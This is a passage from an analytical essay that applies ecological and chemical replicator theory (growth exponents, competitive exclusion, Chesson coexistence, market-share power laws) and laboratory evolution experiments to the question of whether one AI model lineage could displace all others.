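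The takeover could also happen much faster. If every owner compares the two models and runs the better one, a model with a 1% advantage takes over all the machines in a single round. The speed then depends on how quickly owners notice the difference and how much it costs them to switch.

B is also worse off than it was during expansion, because its numbers now fall along with its share. Whether they fall to zero depends on whether the two lineages need the same limiting resource.

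### Growth that isn't exponential

Exponential growth assumes that each copy gives rise to new ones at the same rate, however many there are. Chemists who study self-copying molecules use a more general law, which von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012), in *The monetary growth order*, also apply to money:

dx/dt = k × x^p

Here x is the number of copies, k measures how efficiently they multiply, and the exponent p describes how total growth depends on x. Growth per copy is k × x^(p−1). If p is 1/2, a lineage of 100 copies grows ten times faster per copy than an equally efficient lineage of 10,000. If p is 1, the two grow equally fast per copy, and if p is 2, the larger one grows 100 times faster per copy.

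Even a small departure of the growth exponent p from 1 has a large effect over time. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry calculate that at 5% interest, any sum of money grows 148-fold in a century if p is 1. If p is 0.95, one euro grows 87-fold, but a billion euros grow only 5.5-fold.

The biologists Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1997), in *From Replicators to Reproducers*, thought the first self-copying molecules would have multiplied more slowly than exponentially. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, list the names for the three possible outcomes: "survival of everybody" when p is below 1, survival of the fittest when p is 1, and "survival of the common" when p is above 1.

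When p is below 1, each lineage's final numbers are proportional to k^(1/(1−p)), regardless of its starting numbers. The table shows the result for two lineages, A and B, when A is 10% more efficient than B.

| p | Final ratio of A to B | A's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 52.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 54.8% |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 72.2% |
| 0.99 | about 13,800 | 99.99% |
| 1 | rises without limit | approaches 100% |

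B survives at any p below 1, but its share is almost zero when p is 0.99. Lineages can therefore coexist in the mathematical sense even when the effective number of lineages is very close to 1.

The law also overstates how easily lineages survive. When p is below 1, growth per copy rises without limit as a lineage's numbers approach zero, so no lineage can die out. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (2023) concludes that types with p below 1 can drive out exponential ones, but never the reverse. In *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) replaced the law with a model of the chemistry behind it, in which molecules stop copying while they are stuck to others of their own kind. In that model, a rare type has a maximum growth rate, and it dies out if the rest of the community grows faster than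 that.

Kovács and colleagues also found that when the system can hold a larger total population, a single exponential type takes up the whole increase, while the numbers of the self-limiting types stay the same. Suppose ten self-limiting lineages and one exponential lineage have 1,000 copies each. If total capacity rises from 11,000 to a million, the exponential lineage ends up with 990,000 copies, or 99%. The others still have 1,000 copies each, but chance events are now much more likely to eliminate them than to eliminate the exponential lineage. Since no AI lineage can copy itself infinitely fast, this model is probably a better guide than the simple law.

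When p is above 1, a lineage with an early lead can beat a more efficient one. If p is 2, the lineage with the larger product of k and starting numbers wins. Suppose two equally efficient lineages start with 60,000 and 40,000 copies, and the larger one initially grows at 60% a year. After a year and a half they have 600,000 and 100,000 copies, and the larger lineage's share has risen from 60% to 86%. The smaller lineage would have needed to be more than 1.5 times as efficient as the larger one to win.

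In this example, the formula gives the leader infinitely many copies after 20 months, so it must stop applying before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. For AI research, this is the time one round of improvement takes to feed into the next. Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end once developers can't shorten that time further. If both lineages then grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares stay constant, so a temporary phase with p above 1 could leave a permanent imbalance.

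### What might set p for AI copies

If each copy earns enough to pay for new copies at a constant rate and hardware is available at a steady price, p is 1. Other arrangements give other values of p.

A lineage with a market of its own may lower its own pay as it grows. In the earlier worked example, the value of the last copy's work was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so total revenue rose with the square root of that number. If the lineage spent all its revenue on new machines, p would be 1/2. (Running costs would slow its growth further and eventually stop it.)

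This protects smaller lineages only if each lineage mainly lowers its own pay. Meszéna and Szathmáry show that if growth slows with the total number of copies of all types, being rare brings no advantage and the fitter type wins. Two interchangeable coding models that sell to the same customers are in this position. A coding model and a medical model might both survive, because a glut of coding models barely lowers the pay for medical work. A shortage of chips gives rare lineages no protection, because it raises costs for everyone.

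Today, companies rather than copies buy the machines. If a developer receives a fixed number of chips each month, regardless of how many copies it already runs, p is 0 and the lineages' shares settle at the ratio of their chip deliveries. Whoever allocates the chips then influences the outcome more than any difference between the models does.

Values above 1 are most plausible when copies improve their own lineage. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry cite the economist Brian Arthur's argument that knowledge-based firms have increasing returns, while firms based on natural resources have diminishing returns. A larger AI lineage might generate more data about its mistakes, get discounts on hardware and have more copies available for research.

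Ord sets out what determines the exponent for research. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Doubling the AI's efficiency then doubles the number of researchers that the hardware can run, and the efficiency grows by the same power law, with exponent

r = 1 + λ − β

Here λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, while β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2, and if β rises to 0.8, r falls to 0.8. The same lineage could therefore have increasing returns for a few years and diminishing returns afterwards.

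Increasing returns favour the leader only if it keeps its discoveries to itself. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the same problem for national economies. An economy with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the rest if the other economies trade with each other, because they then grow as one larger bloc. By the same reasoning, several small lineages could together outgrow a bigger one that works alone if their developers share research.

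According to the essay, copying is a more serious obstacle for a leader, because laggards can imitate technology without paying to discover it. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that leaks and spying happen at an ordinary human pace, so they wouldn't speed up to match a leader progressing 100 times faster than normal. This is a good reply if people do the copying, but it is weaker if the laggard's own AI can learn from the leader's products, or if somebody steals the weights, since one theft delivers years of progress at once.

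### Copies that fail together

Steady growth rates leave out accidents that hit a whole lineage at once. The usual model of such shocks comes from Brennan and Lo's *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012). In their example, animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In sunny generations, which come 75% of the time, each animal in the valley has three offspring and those on the plateau have none. In rainy generations it is the other way round.

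Animals that always nest in the valley have the most offspring on average, 2.25 each. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, a type that did this grew from 10 animals to 15.9 million in 13 generations, and then rain killed them all. A type whose members each chose the valley with a probability of 75% had 174 million animals after 25 generations. If each animal had had its own weather, the valley type would have outgrown the other, because rain would have hit only about a quarter of its members in any generation.

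Because growth factors multiply from one period to the next, success in the long run depends on the average of their logarithms, and one factor near zero can cancel many good ones. Suppose lineage A doubles in nine periods out of ten and loses 99.9% of its copies in the other, while B grows by 20% in every period. Over ten periods their numbers change by these factors:

A: 2⁹ × 0.001 ≈ 0.51

B: 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

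A's average growth factor per period is 1.8 and B's is 1.2, yet A shrinks by half while B grows sixfold. If A's copies failed independently, A would grow about 357-fold.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* applies Brennan and Lo's model to AI lineages with shared weights. A lineage can protect itself if some of its copies behave in a way that does well in normal times and others in a way that does well after a failure. It loses this protection if all its copies behave the same way in each generation, even if that shared behavior is chosen at random, because they then all do well or badly together.

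Selection can be slow even when there are shocks. The paper derives a minimum for the average time a rare lineage takes to catch up with a common one. If the rare lineage starts with 1% of the copies and its average logarithmic growth is higher by 0.01 per generation, catching up takes at least 460 generations on average. The paper counts one cycle of training and deployment as a generation. Each cycle lasts three months to a year, so this would take at least 115 years. Over short periods, luck can easily outweigh such a small difference in growth.

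Unlike Brennan and Lo's animals, a software lineage can survive a crash that stops every running copy, if somebody still has the weights and the machines to run them. The crash may only set work back a few days. A flaw in the weights is more dangerous, because reloading the file brings the flaw back. In a full market, rivals could take over the machines while the developer looks for a repair, and the machines' owners might not switch back.

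Owners can also protect themselves against failures in ways that a lineage can't. Copies of the same model can all fail together, so a company has a reason to keep a second, unrelated model in use even if it is slightly worse. If one model fails, the company loses only part of its workforce. Running both models on the same cloud provider would remove much of that protection.

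## When one lineage drives out the rest and when several persist

Growth rates determine how fast a lineage's share falls, but whether it reaches zero depends on which resources limit the lineages. If a single resource limits them all, ecologists expect all but one to die out, which they call competitive exclusion. If the lineages depend partly on different resources, several can last indefinitely.

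### Gause's test tubes and Hardin's principle

The Russian biologist Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria, in the same test tube and reported the results in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He started with 20 of each, replaced the liquid every day with a fresh dose of bacteria, and removed a tenth of the animals daily to count them. Both species grew for the first five to eight days, until they were eating all the food. After that, each daily removal freed some food, and *P. aurelia*, which multiplied faster, took more of it than its removed members had been eating. *P. caudatum* dwindled and disappeared, although it did well in a tube of its own.

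*The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) states the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." This means that if two populations that don't interbreed live in the same way in the same place, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it eventually replaces the other. Hardin added that no two real growth rates are exactly equal, so one population always multiplies faster.

Hardin imagines a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank takes half of each account. The second depositor eventually has all the money. But if they start with equal savings, it takes about 47,000 years for that depositor to hold 99% of the total, so the final outcome may be too distant to matter.

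The principle also doesn't determine which competitor wins. For more than a decade, the ecologist Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some fixed conditions it wasn't always the same species.

Experiments cannot refute the principle either. As Hardin conceded, an ecologist who finds two similar species living together will conclude that they differ in some unnoticed way. He defended the principle on the grounds that scientists test whole systems of ideas rather than single laws, and that it obliges them to explain every apparent case of coexistence. For AI, the survival of several lineages today is therefore weak evidence that they have separate niches, because exclusion may still be under way.

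### Why the fastest-growing lineage can lose

Gause's winner was the faster grower, but a slower one can also win. The ecologist Tilman (1980) studied competition through what each species does to its resources. In the rule that came out of this work, as Simha (2022) summarises it, the winner is the species that can persist on the least of the shared resource. The standard model is

growth per member = m × R / (K + R) − d

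R is the amount of the resource available, m is the fastest rate at which a type can multiply, K is the amount of resource at which it multiplies half as fast as that, and d is the rate at which it loses members. Its numbers hold steady when R equals

R* = d × K / (m − d)

and shrink when R is lower. The table compares two types.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| m | 1 | 0.6 |
| K | 1 | 0.2 |
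| d | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Net growth when the resource is unlimited | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| R*, the least it can live on | 0.25 | 0.1 |

While the resource is abundant, A grows up to twice as fast as B. As both multiply, they use up more of it, and once R falls below 1, B grows faster. At R = 0.25, A can only hold its numbers steady, while B still grows at a rate of 0.13. That growth pushes R down to 0.1, where B stops growing too and A shrinks at a rate of 0.11. If these are monthly rates, A's numbers then halve about every six months, so A can die out even after leading throughout the expansion.

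A higher loss rate can reverse the result, because it keeps the resource plentiful and so favors faster growth. In this example, A wins if d is above 0.5. *Microbial experiments reveal surprising tradeoff*, an account of laboratory work with bacteria, likewise predicts that, in general, the faster grower does better when experimenters discard more of the culture at each transfer.

Ju and DeAngelis (2008) note in "The R* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem" that nearly all the support for the rule comes from microbes and plankton. AI copies, like microbes, can multiply quickly and are nearly identical, so the rule is a more natural starting point for them than for trees.

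For AI copies, R corresponds to the pay for a standard hour of work. Each lineage has a break-even rate, the lowest pay that covers its running cost, and in a full market the lineage with the lowest break-even rate survives. In the earlier worked example, copies ended up earning $1 an hour, the same as their running cost. If a new lineage does 5% more work on the same machine, owners add copies of it until a standard hour of work sells for about 95 cents. The old lineage's copies still cost $1 an hour to run, so each now loses about 5 cents an hour.

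Shulman made this argument about emulations bidding for hardware. Once wages are at subsistence, a new lineage with even a modest lead in productivity could outbid the others for machines, and emulations that live on their wages could no longer afford to run. When building slows down, the developer that fills new data centres fastest may therefore lose to one whose model costs less to run. But if chips become obsolete quickly and owners have to keep filling new ones, filling them fast stays valuable for longer.

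Shulman's argument applies to lineages that must earn enough to cover their costs. An owner with other income can run a weaker lineage at a loss, as a government might do to avoid depending on a foreign model. That lineage survives for as long as its owner is able and willing to cover the loss.

### What lets several types coexist

*P. caudatum* could coexist in a tube with another species, *P. bursaria*. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook illustration of Gause's results, *P. caudatum* fed mainly on floating bacteria and *P. bursaria* mainly on yeast. Each species therefore ran short of its own food before it could starve the other.

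Ecologists have often generalised this into a rule, though not a strict law, that there can be only as many species as limiting resources. *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources* (Armstrong and McGehee, 1976) presents a model in which any number of species can live on four resources. Earlier proofs of the rule had assumed that growth rises linearly with the supply of resources.

*The Paradox of the Plankton* (Hutchinson, 1961) describes an apparent natural exception to the rule. Many species of floating algae live together in open water, which offers few separate habitats, and they need much the same nutrients. In summer these nutrients are so scarce that competition should be severe, and one species should drive out the others. Hutchinson observed that most critics of the exclusion principle seemed to believe that nature never reaches the equilibrium the principle assumes.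 If the weather favours one species this month and another the next, conditions may change before any species eliminates the rest.

However, change alone may only delay exclusion. It preserves several types only if it gives each type conditions in which to recover after becoming rare. Chesson's *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* gives the example of desert annual plants, which are thought to coexist because different species do well in different years.

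Chesson's condition for two types to coexist is

ρ < κ₁ / κ₂ < 1 / ρ

κ (kappa) measures how well a type is adapted to its surroundings on average, which Chesson calls its fitness. ρ (rho) measures how much two types' needs overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ρ is 2/3, one type can be up to 1.5 times as fit as the other without driving it out. If ρ is 0.95, a fitness lead of just over 5% is enough to drive the other out.

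Ecologists call anything that narrows the gap in fitness an equalising effect. A stabilising effect makes each type limit its own growth more than its rival's, usually because the two need different things. Equalising effects help a weaker type only if there is also some stabilising effect. If two types are equally fit and have exactly the same needs, their numbers drift at random until one is gone.

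Types that coexist may still be very unequal. The table gives the weaker type's final share in the simplest symmetrical version of the model.

| Stronger type's fitness ÷ weaker type's | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.67 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 46% | 44% | 27% |
| 1.10 | 43% | 38% | 5% |
| 1.25 | 33% | 22% | 0% |
| 1.50 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

With an overlap of 0.9 and a 10% lead, both types survive, but the effective number of types is only 1.1.

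Natural enemies can also stabilise coexistence. A parasite that lives on one species spreads when that species is common and declines when it is rare, which gives rare species some protection. Rare AI models would be protected in a similar way if attackers wrote exploits only for the most widely used model. An enemy that attacks every type equally does not have this effect.

Separate territories also preserve different lineages, as long as the resources in each are used and renewed locally. If two blocs ban each other's models and make their own chips, the best lineage in each bloc can survive even if one is far better than the other. This protection is weaker if both blocs buy from the same limited supply of chips.

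### Do AI lineages have niches?

AI models differ in what they are good at. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) analysed data from OpenRouter and from LM Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, but kept advantages in particular categories. The field at the top became more crowded, and usage spread across more developers.

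Raman and colleagues also modelled developers who divide their investment between abilities. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive in one ability as in the other, and there is an equilibrium in which each invests only in its strength. In another, a shared ranking rewards two developers with very different strengths for the same mix of abilities, so their models end up with almost identical profiles.

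Customers treat the models as imperfect substitutes. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that many apps on OpenRouter used several models at once, and that some new models mainly attracted new users while others took users from rivals. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of business teams had switched providers in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Businesses tended to add providers rather than replace them.

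Even so, the leader changed between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Concentration changed much less. The effective number of providers was about 3.5 in 2025 and between 2.7 and 3.7 in 2023, depending on how the other providers split the remaining spending.

Some of this is only habit or the cost of switching, which slow replacement but don't help a lineage recover once it has become rare. Demand for a second, unrelated model as insurance against shared failures is closer to a real niche, because it favours lineages the buyer doesn't already depend on.

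A niche protects a specialist only if generalists can't do the same job for the same pay. A bird with a beak suited to large seeds may be clumsy with small ones, but a single set of weights can draft contracts and write code, and an adapter or a new prompt can fit it to a particular trade. The most durable trade-off for AI is probably between ability and running cost. Large models can do harder work, while small ones can do simple work for less. But a developer can sell both and fill dozens of niches with fine-tuned branches of one lineage, so even where separate niches could support several lineages, one may occupy them all.

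### What imitation does

*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) describes a simulation in which competing programs come to specialise in different conditions, even without any bonus for doing so. This happens because only the best performer in each round learns, and the losers can't copy its improvement.

AI developers, by contrast, can often copy whoever is ahead. Copying narrows the gap in fitness, which helps weaker lineages survive, but it also makes the models more alike, which removes their niches. In Chesson's terms, the fitness ratio and the niche overlap both move towards 1. Several lineages may then survive for years without separate niches to protect them, and a developer that gets 5% ahead and can't be copied quickly could take the whole market.

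Drift could also eliminate one of two equally good models, and it would do so faster when there are fewer separate decisions. Suppose half of all buyers use each model, and buyers take turns copying the choice of another buyer picked at random. One model disappears after an average of about 69,000 rounds with 100,000 buyers, but after only about 34 rounds with 50 large buyers.

Imitation can reduce the number of lineages while the companies that own them stay separate. If a trailing company trains its own model to match the leader's, both lineages survive. If it replaces its model with the leader's published weights, its own lineage ends. Merging two developers' models resembles interbreeding, which the exclusion principle explicitly does not cover. In each case the companies can still undercut each other or make different decisions about whom to serve.

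Owners can also see exclusion coming and try to prevent it. Hardin noted that a business that doubts it will win can form a cartel, lobby for protective laws or sell a slightly different product. Governments can also try to prevent exclusion by passing laws against monopoly. Several owners may therefore persist because they or their governments have restrained competition.

### Hanson's few hundred clans

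Hanson forecast an economy of trillions or more emulations, most of them from a few hundred well-known clans, though probably no clan would have more than a third of the total. Members of a clan could share a reputation, and customers might prefer types they already knew. He expected a few clans to dominate each occupation, much as a few firms dominate most product categories.

The comparison with firms relies on data from Kohli and Sah (2006), in *Some Empirical Regularities in Market Shares*, which covers 1,171 brands in 91 categories of food and sporting goods. They found that market shares in each category fit the formula

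share = A × (a + rank)^(−b)

where A, a and b are constants for that category. The larger b is, the faster shares fall from one rank to the next, if a stays the same.

If a is 0 and b is 1, the second-largest competitor is half the size of the largest, and the third-largest is one third the size of the largest. With 300 clans, the largest would have 16% of the total, and the effective number of clans would be 24. If b is 2, the largest would have 61%, and the effective number would be 2.5. The largest share passes one third when b is about 1.37. Hanson's ceiling therefore requires b to be not far above 1 for the whole economy, which is roughly the value Hanson reports for the sizes of today's cities and firms.

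Hanson read the exponents within single product categories as showing that a few big firms usually hold most of the market. But the exponent b alone is a poor guide to how concentrated a market is, because a large value of a makes the top brands closer in size. In one food category with 21 brands, b is 3.35 and a is 16.9, so the leading brand sells only about 20% more than the second and has roughly 15% of the market. If a were 0, it would sell ten times as much as the second.

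The data are also limited because Kohli and Sah left out brands with less than 1% of a market, and about half of the food categories had fewer than ten brands. *Category–level drivers of the market share–rank power law relationship*, a later study of 790 categories of packaged goods, found more equal shares where promotions were common and less equal ones where prices were high. There is therefore no standard exponent to apply to minds. The largest share in Hanson's account of the brand data was 75%, so a single clan could dominate an occupation even if no clan had a third of the whole economy.

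Whether the same clan leads many occupations matters more. Suppose the leading clan in every occupation does 60% of its work. If there are 300 equally large occupations, each with a different leader, leading one gives a clan only 0.2% of all work. But a clan that leads in occupations making up 60% of the economy does at least 36% of all work.

Hanson's ceiling is therefore most plausible if different people are best at different jobs, as great surgeons are rarely great programmers. Hanson inferred that firms do badly when they handle too many kinds of product, and suggested that they might merge into a few giants if they had a better way to manage diverse products. General-purpose models remove much of that difficulty when the product is labour, since a developer can sell the same weights to hospitals, law firms and software companies. Anthropic's 40% share of business spending in 2025 was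 already above a third, although that figure covers only one owner in one market. If general models keep matching specialists at their own work, a few lineages of trained models could hold far larger shares than Hanson expected for emulated people.

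## Experiments with replicating molecules and microbes

Gause put two species in a tube, and one of them disappeared. Later experimenters started with a single kind of molecule or bacterium, and competitors arose through copying errors. These experiments more closely resemble the case of an AI model whose modified descendants compete for hardware. Most of the experimenters counted the distinct branches of the original lineage, which biologists also call lineages.

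### Viral RNA selected for speed

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and an enzyme called replicase copies the strand. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put this RNA in a test tube with purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube of enzyme and building blocks. They made 74 such transfers, shortening the copying time in stages to 15, 10, 7 and then 5 minutes, for a total of less than 14 hours of copying.

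After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83% of their length, and the replicase was making RNA 2.6 times as fast as at the start. Because each molecule needed only 17% as much RNA, new molecules appeared 15 times as fast (2.6 / 0.17 ≈ 15). The samples from the ninth to the thirtieth transfer contained molecules of two main sizes. Those from the 38th onwards contained only one, although molecules of the same size could still have differed in sequence.

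In nature this RNA has to carry the instructions for the replicase and for the virus's protein coat, or the infection stops. In the tubes, the experimenters supplied the enzyme and moved the molecules to each new tube. An RNA molecule needed only the parts that the replicase recognises, and everything else made it slower to copy. The transfers removed types that copied too slowly. Each transfer moved about a twelfth of the liquid, so a type had to multiply about twelvefold between transfers to keep up its numbers. That meant doubling every 5.5 minutes on average at the beginning of the experiment and every 1.4 minutes at the end. Every type used the same enzyme in the same well-mixed liquid, so slower types had no separate place to recover.

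*Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems*, a review, points out that an enzyme copied the RNA in these tubes; the RNA didn't copy itself. Model weights similarly depend on something else to copy them. The experimenters also set the selection criterion, and the result followed it closely. When the same laboratory later changed the conditions, it obtained variants that could multiply despite chemicals that interfere with copying. A developer that selects agents only for speed and low cost should likewise expect to lose abilities that its tests don't measure.

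### One RNA that became five

Losing genes is riskier for an RNA that has to encode its own replicase, the enzyme that copies it. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) enclosed such an RNA in tiny water droplets in oil, together with the bacterial machinery that translates RNA into protein. They kept the droplets at 37 °C for five hours, then diluted them fivefold with fresh droplets and stirred hard, so that droplets fused, split and exchanged their contents. Including their earlier work, they did this 240 times, or 1,200 hours in total.

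Shortened molecules appeared here too, because copying sometimes deleted part of the replicase gene and left a parasite about a quarter as long as the original. A parasite can multiply only where a complete RNA, called a host, is making the replicase enzyme. A droplet containing only parasites produces no new RNA, which may be why parasites never took over.

Until about round 190, each host lineage's share of the hosts swung between almost zero and almost 100%. Over about the last 50 rounds, three host lineages and two parasite lineages persisted together. Two further runs also ended with several host and parasite lineages, but both had branched off from the main run at about round 75 and so shared its early history. The host lineages didn't need equal shares to persist. Each stayed above 3% of the hosts, but shares of 94%, 3% and 3% would also meet that threshold, and the effective number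 of host lineages would then be only 1.1.

To find out what held the group together, Mizuuchi and his colleagues isolated the most common RNA from each lineage and measured which enzymes copied which RNAs. One host, B, made an enzyme that copied all five. One parasite was a specialist that only host B's enzyme copied well, and the other was a generalist that any host's enzyme could copy. When the researchers put the five together again, the third host soon disappeared, perhaps because it depended on another RNA that had not been isolated. The other four lasted for at least 22 rounds. The team also used a simulation to predict what would usually happen if one of the four were missing.

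| Missing | Lost as a result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Host A | General parasite | The specialist parasite is better adapted to host B |
| Host B | Specialist parasite | No other enzyme copies it |
| Specialist parasite | Host A | Host B multiplies slightly faster and resists the general parasite better |
| General parasite | Host B, then the specialist parasite | Only host B still has a parasite, so host A outcompetes it |

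Laboratory experiments confirmed only the case without host B. In the other three cases, the missing RNA soon reappeared through contamination or new mutations.

Oddly, removing a parasite can cause a host to die out. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, a follow-up that combined simulations with experiments, reports that adding a parasite to two hosts produced a group that could persist under a wider range of conditions than adding a third host did. This is the protection that specialised enemies give to rare types, and here copying errors alone produced it.

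### Twelve populations on one sugar

The biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in 1988 and has kept them going in the same simple conditions. He describes the routine in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*. Each day the bacteria use up a small amount of glucose, and 1% of each population then goes into a fresh flask, where it grows back a hundredfold in about 6.7 generations. The bacteria don't exchange genes, so all variation comes from new mutations. The experimenters don't choose which cells survive, but the routine favours cells that start growing soon after a transfer and then grow fast. *Measuring Fitness in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* (Barrick, Blount and colleagues, 2023) reports that the populations had passed 77,000 generations by 2023.

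With one limiting sugar in a well-mixed flask, competitive exclusion should leave each population with a single type, except briefly, while a better one replaces it. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) checked this by sequencing DNA from all twelve populations every 500 generations up to generation 60,000, or about 25 years of daily transfers. At least nine of the twelve had split into lineages that did not displace each other, according to an account of the study by the Russian website Vechnaya Molodost (2017).

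*Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, a later reanalysis, notes that the lineages coexisted for more than 10,000 generations in some populations. Meanwhile, new mutations kept spreading through each lineage separately. This is strong evidence against slow exclusion, because if the lineages had been competing for exactly the same thing, one of those beneficial mutations should have let its lineage take over the whole flask.

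Biologists understand one of these pairs particularly well, and call its two types L and S because they form large and small colonies. L grows about 20% faster on glucose. By the formula for two exponential lineages, that advantage would take L from 1% to 99% of the population in about 66 doublings of S, or less than two weeks of daily transfers. Instead, the two coexisted for more than 14,000 generations, or nearly six years.

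Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, traced the coexistence to acetate, a waste product. L's fast growth requires it to break down glucose in a way that releases acetate. When the glucose runs out, both types stop growing while they adjust to living on acetate, and S restarts sooner. S gains when it is rare because the abundant L leaves it more acetate. When L is rare, there is little acetate, so L's faster growth on glucose matters more.

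Mukherjee and colleagues mixed the two types at ratios of 10 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 10, and all the mixtures settled into stable coexistence within days. They then ended the coexistence in two ways. When they added plenty of acetate, S no longer depended on L's waste, and L died out. When they replaced the glucose with glycerol, on which the bacteria release no acetate, S outcompeted L because it grows faster on glycerol. The glucose had in effect supplied two foods, the sugar itself and the acetate released from it. In their simulations, adding a third type always eliminated one of the three.

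Such pairs may be less common than the twelve flasks suggest. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* reports a comparable experiment with yeast and raises doubts about how general stable coexistence is. A type can also lose its niche to the other. Over tens of thousands of generations, L gradually came to use more of the foods that S had lived on. In other tests, when researchers grew one of the two types alone, it repeatedly split into two again, so its descendants could fill both niches.

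### Still tubes and shaken tubes

In 1998 two biologists at Oxford tested whether physical surroundings alone could decide how many types survive. They put identical cells of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium from a sugar-beet leaf, into small vials of broth. They shook some of the vials, left the others standing, and kept everything else the same. Within three days the still vials held visibly different types, which lasted for the ten days of the experiment, while the shaken vials held only the original type.

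An unshaken vial contains more than one environment. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* explains that oxygen becomes unevenly distributed in it, and that cells which make a sticky film can attach to the glass and form a mat at the surface. These cells are called "wrinkly spreaders" after the look of their colonies. The original smooth type lives in the liquid below. The review *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* reports that a third type, the "fuzzy spreader", forms rafts at the surface, which collapse and form again, although it seemed at first to live at the airless bottom.

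The two Oxford researchers then let ten populations diversify in still vials for a week and used each to start two new populations, one kept still and one shaken. The still populations kept their variety for another two weeks, while the shaken ones soon lost most of theirs. So still conditions both produced the variety and maintained it. When the researchers moved shaken populations back to still vials, variety returned.

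In further tests, the experimenters mixed pairs of types at a ratio of about 1 to 100. The rare type gained in five of the six combinations, all except the fuzzy spreader against the wrinkly type. The wrinkly type limits itself because a mat that grows too heavy sinks and loses its place near the air. It therefore has an advantage when rare that it loses when common.

In still vessels a hundredth of the size, the bacteria diversified far less predictably, partly because smaller populations produce fewer mutants.

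### Three strains on plates and in flasks

In 2002, a team from Stanford and Yale experimented with three strains of *E. coli*. One makes a toxin but grows slowest as a result. The toxin kills the sensitive strain, which otherwise grows fastest. The resistant strain survives the toxin and grows at a rate between the other two. The toxin-maker therefore beats the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain beats the resistant one, and the resistant one beats the toxin-maker, as in rock, paper, scissors.

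The team grew all three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations. Some of the cultures grew on agar plates. Each day the team pressed the plate onto velvet, then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which transferred the colonies and kept their pattern. Other cultures grew in shaken flasks. At the end, all three strains survived on the plates, but only the resistant strain was still detectable in the flasks.

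To check that the difference was not simply due to using agar instead of liquid, the team ran a third treatment on plates but pressed each plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern. The result was almost the same as in the flasks.

On the undisturbed plates, each strain spread into patches of the strain it could beat and lost ground to the strain that could beat it. In the flasks, toxin reached sensitive cells everywhere and eliminated them. This left the resistant strain without a faster-growing competitor, and it won even though it made no toxin. It grew about 1.9 times as fast as the toxin-maker. With the team's daily dilution, the ratio of resistant to toxin-making cells would rise about 22-fold a day, enough for the resistant strain to go from 1% to 99% in three days.

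The team stopped after a week because sensitive cells were producing resistant mutants, which would have changed the competition among the three types, so it is unknown how long all three could have lasted on real plates. In a simulation in which cells affected only their eight nearest neighbours, all three persisted for at least 10,000 turnovers of the population under many different assumptions. Under the same assumptions, all three never lasted that long when every cell could affect every other. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, studied the cases between these extremes, in which individuals move about, and found that all three types persist below a critical level of mobility but only one survives above it.

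Something similar could happen among AI lineages if one used compute to sabotage rivals, another used it for security and a third did neither. But software can move between data centres in minutes, so the lineages' environment would be more like a flask than an undisturbed plate. Somebody would have to maintain barriers, such as export bans or isolated government networks, to recreate the conditions on the plate.

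### Which conditions left one winner

| Experiment | Length | What helped rare types recover | Types at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral RNA in tubes | Under 14 hours | Nothing | 1 |
| RNA in droplets | 1,200 hours | Parasites that hold back particular hosts | 5 |
| *E. coli* on glucose | 60,000 generations | Waste that another type eats (in the best-studied pair) | 2 or more in at least 9 of 12 populations |
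| *P. fluorescens*, still | 10 days | Separate zones, and mats that sink when too heavy | 3 main types |
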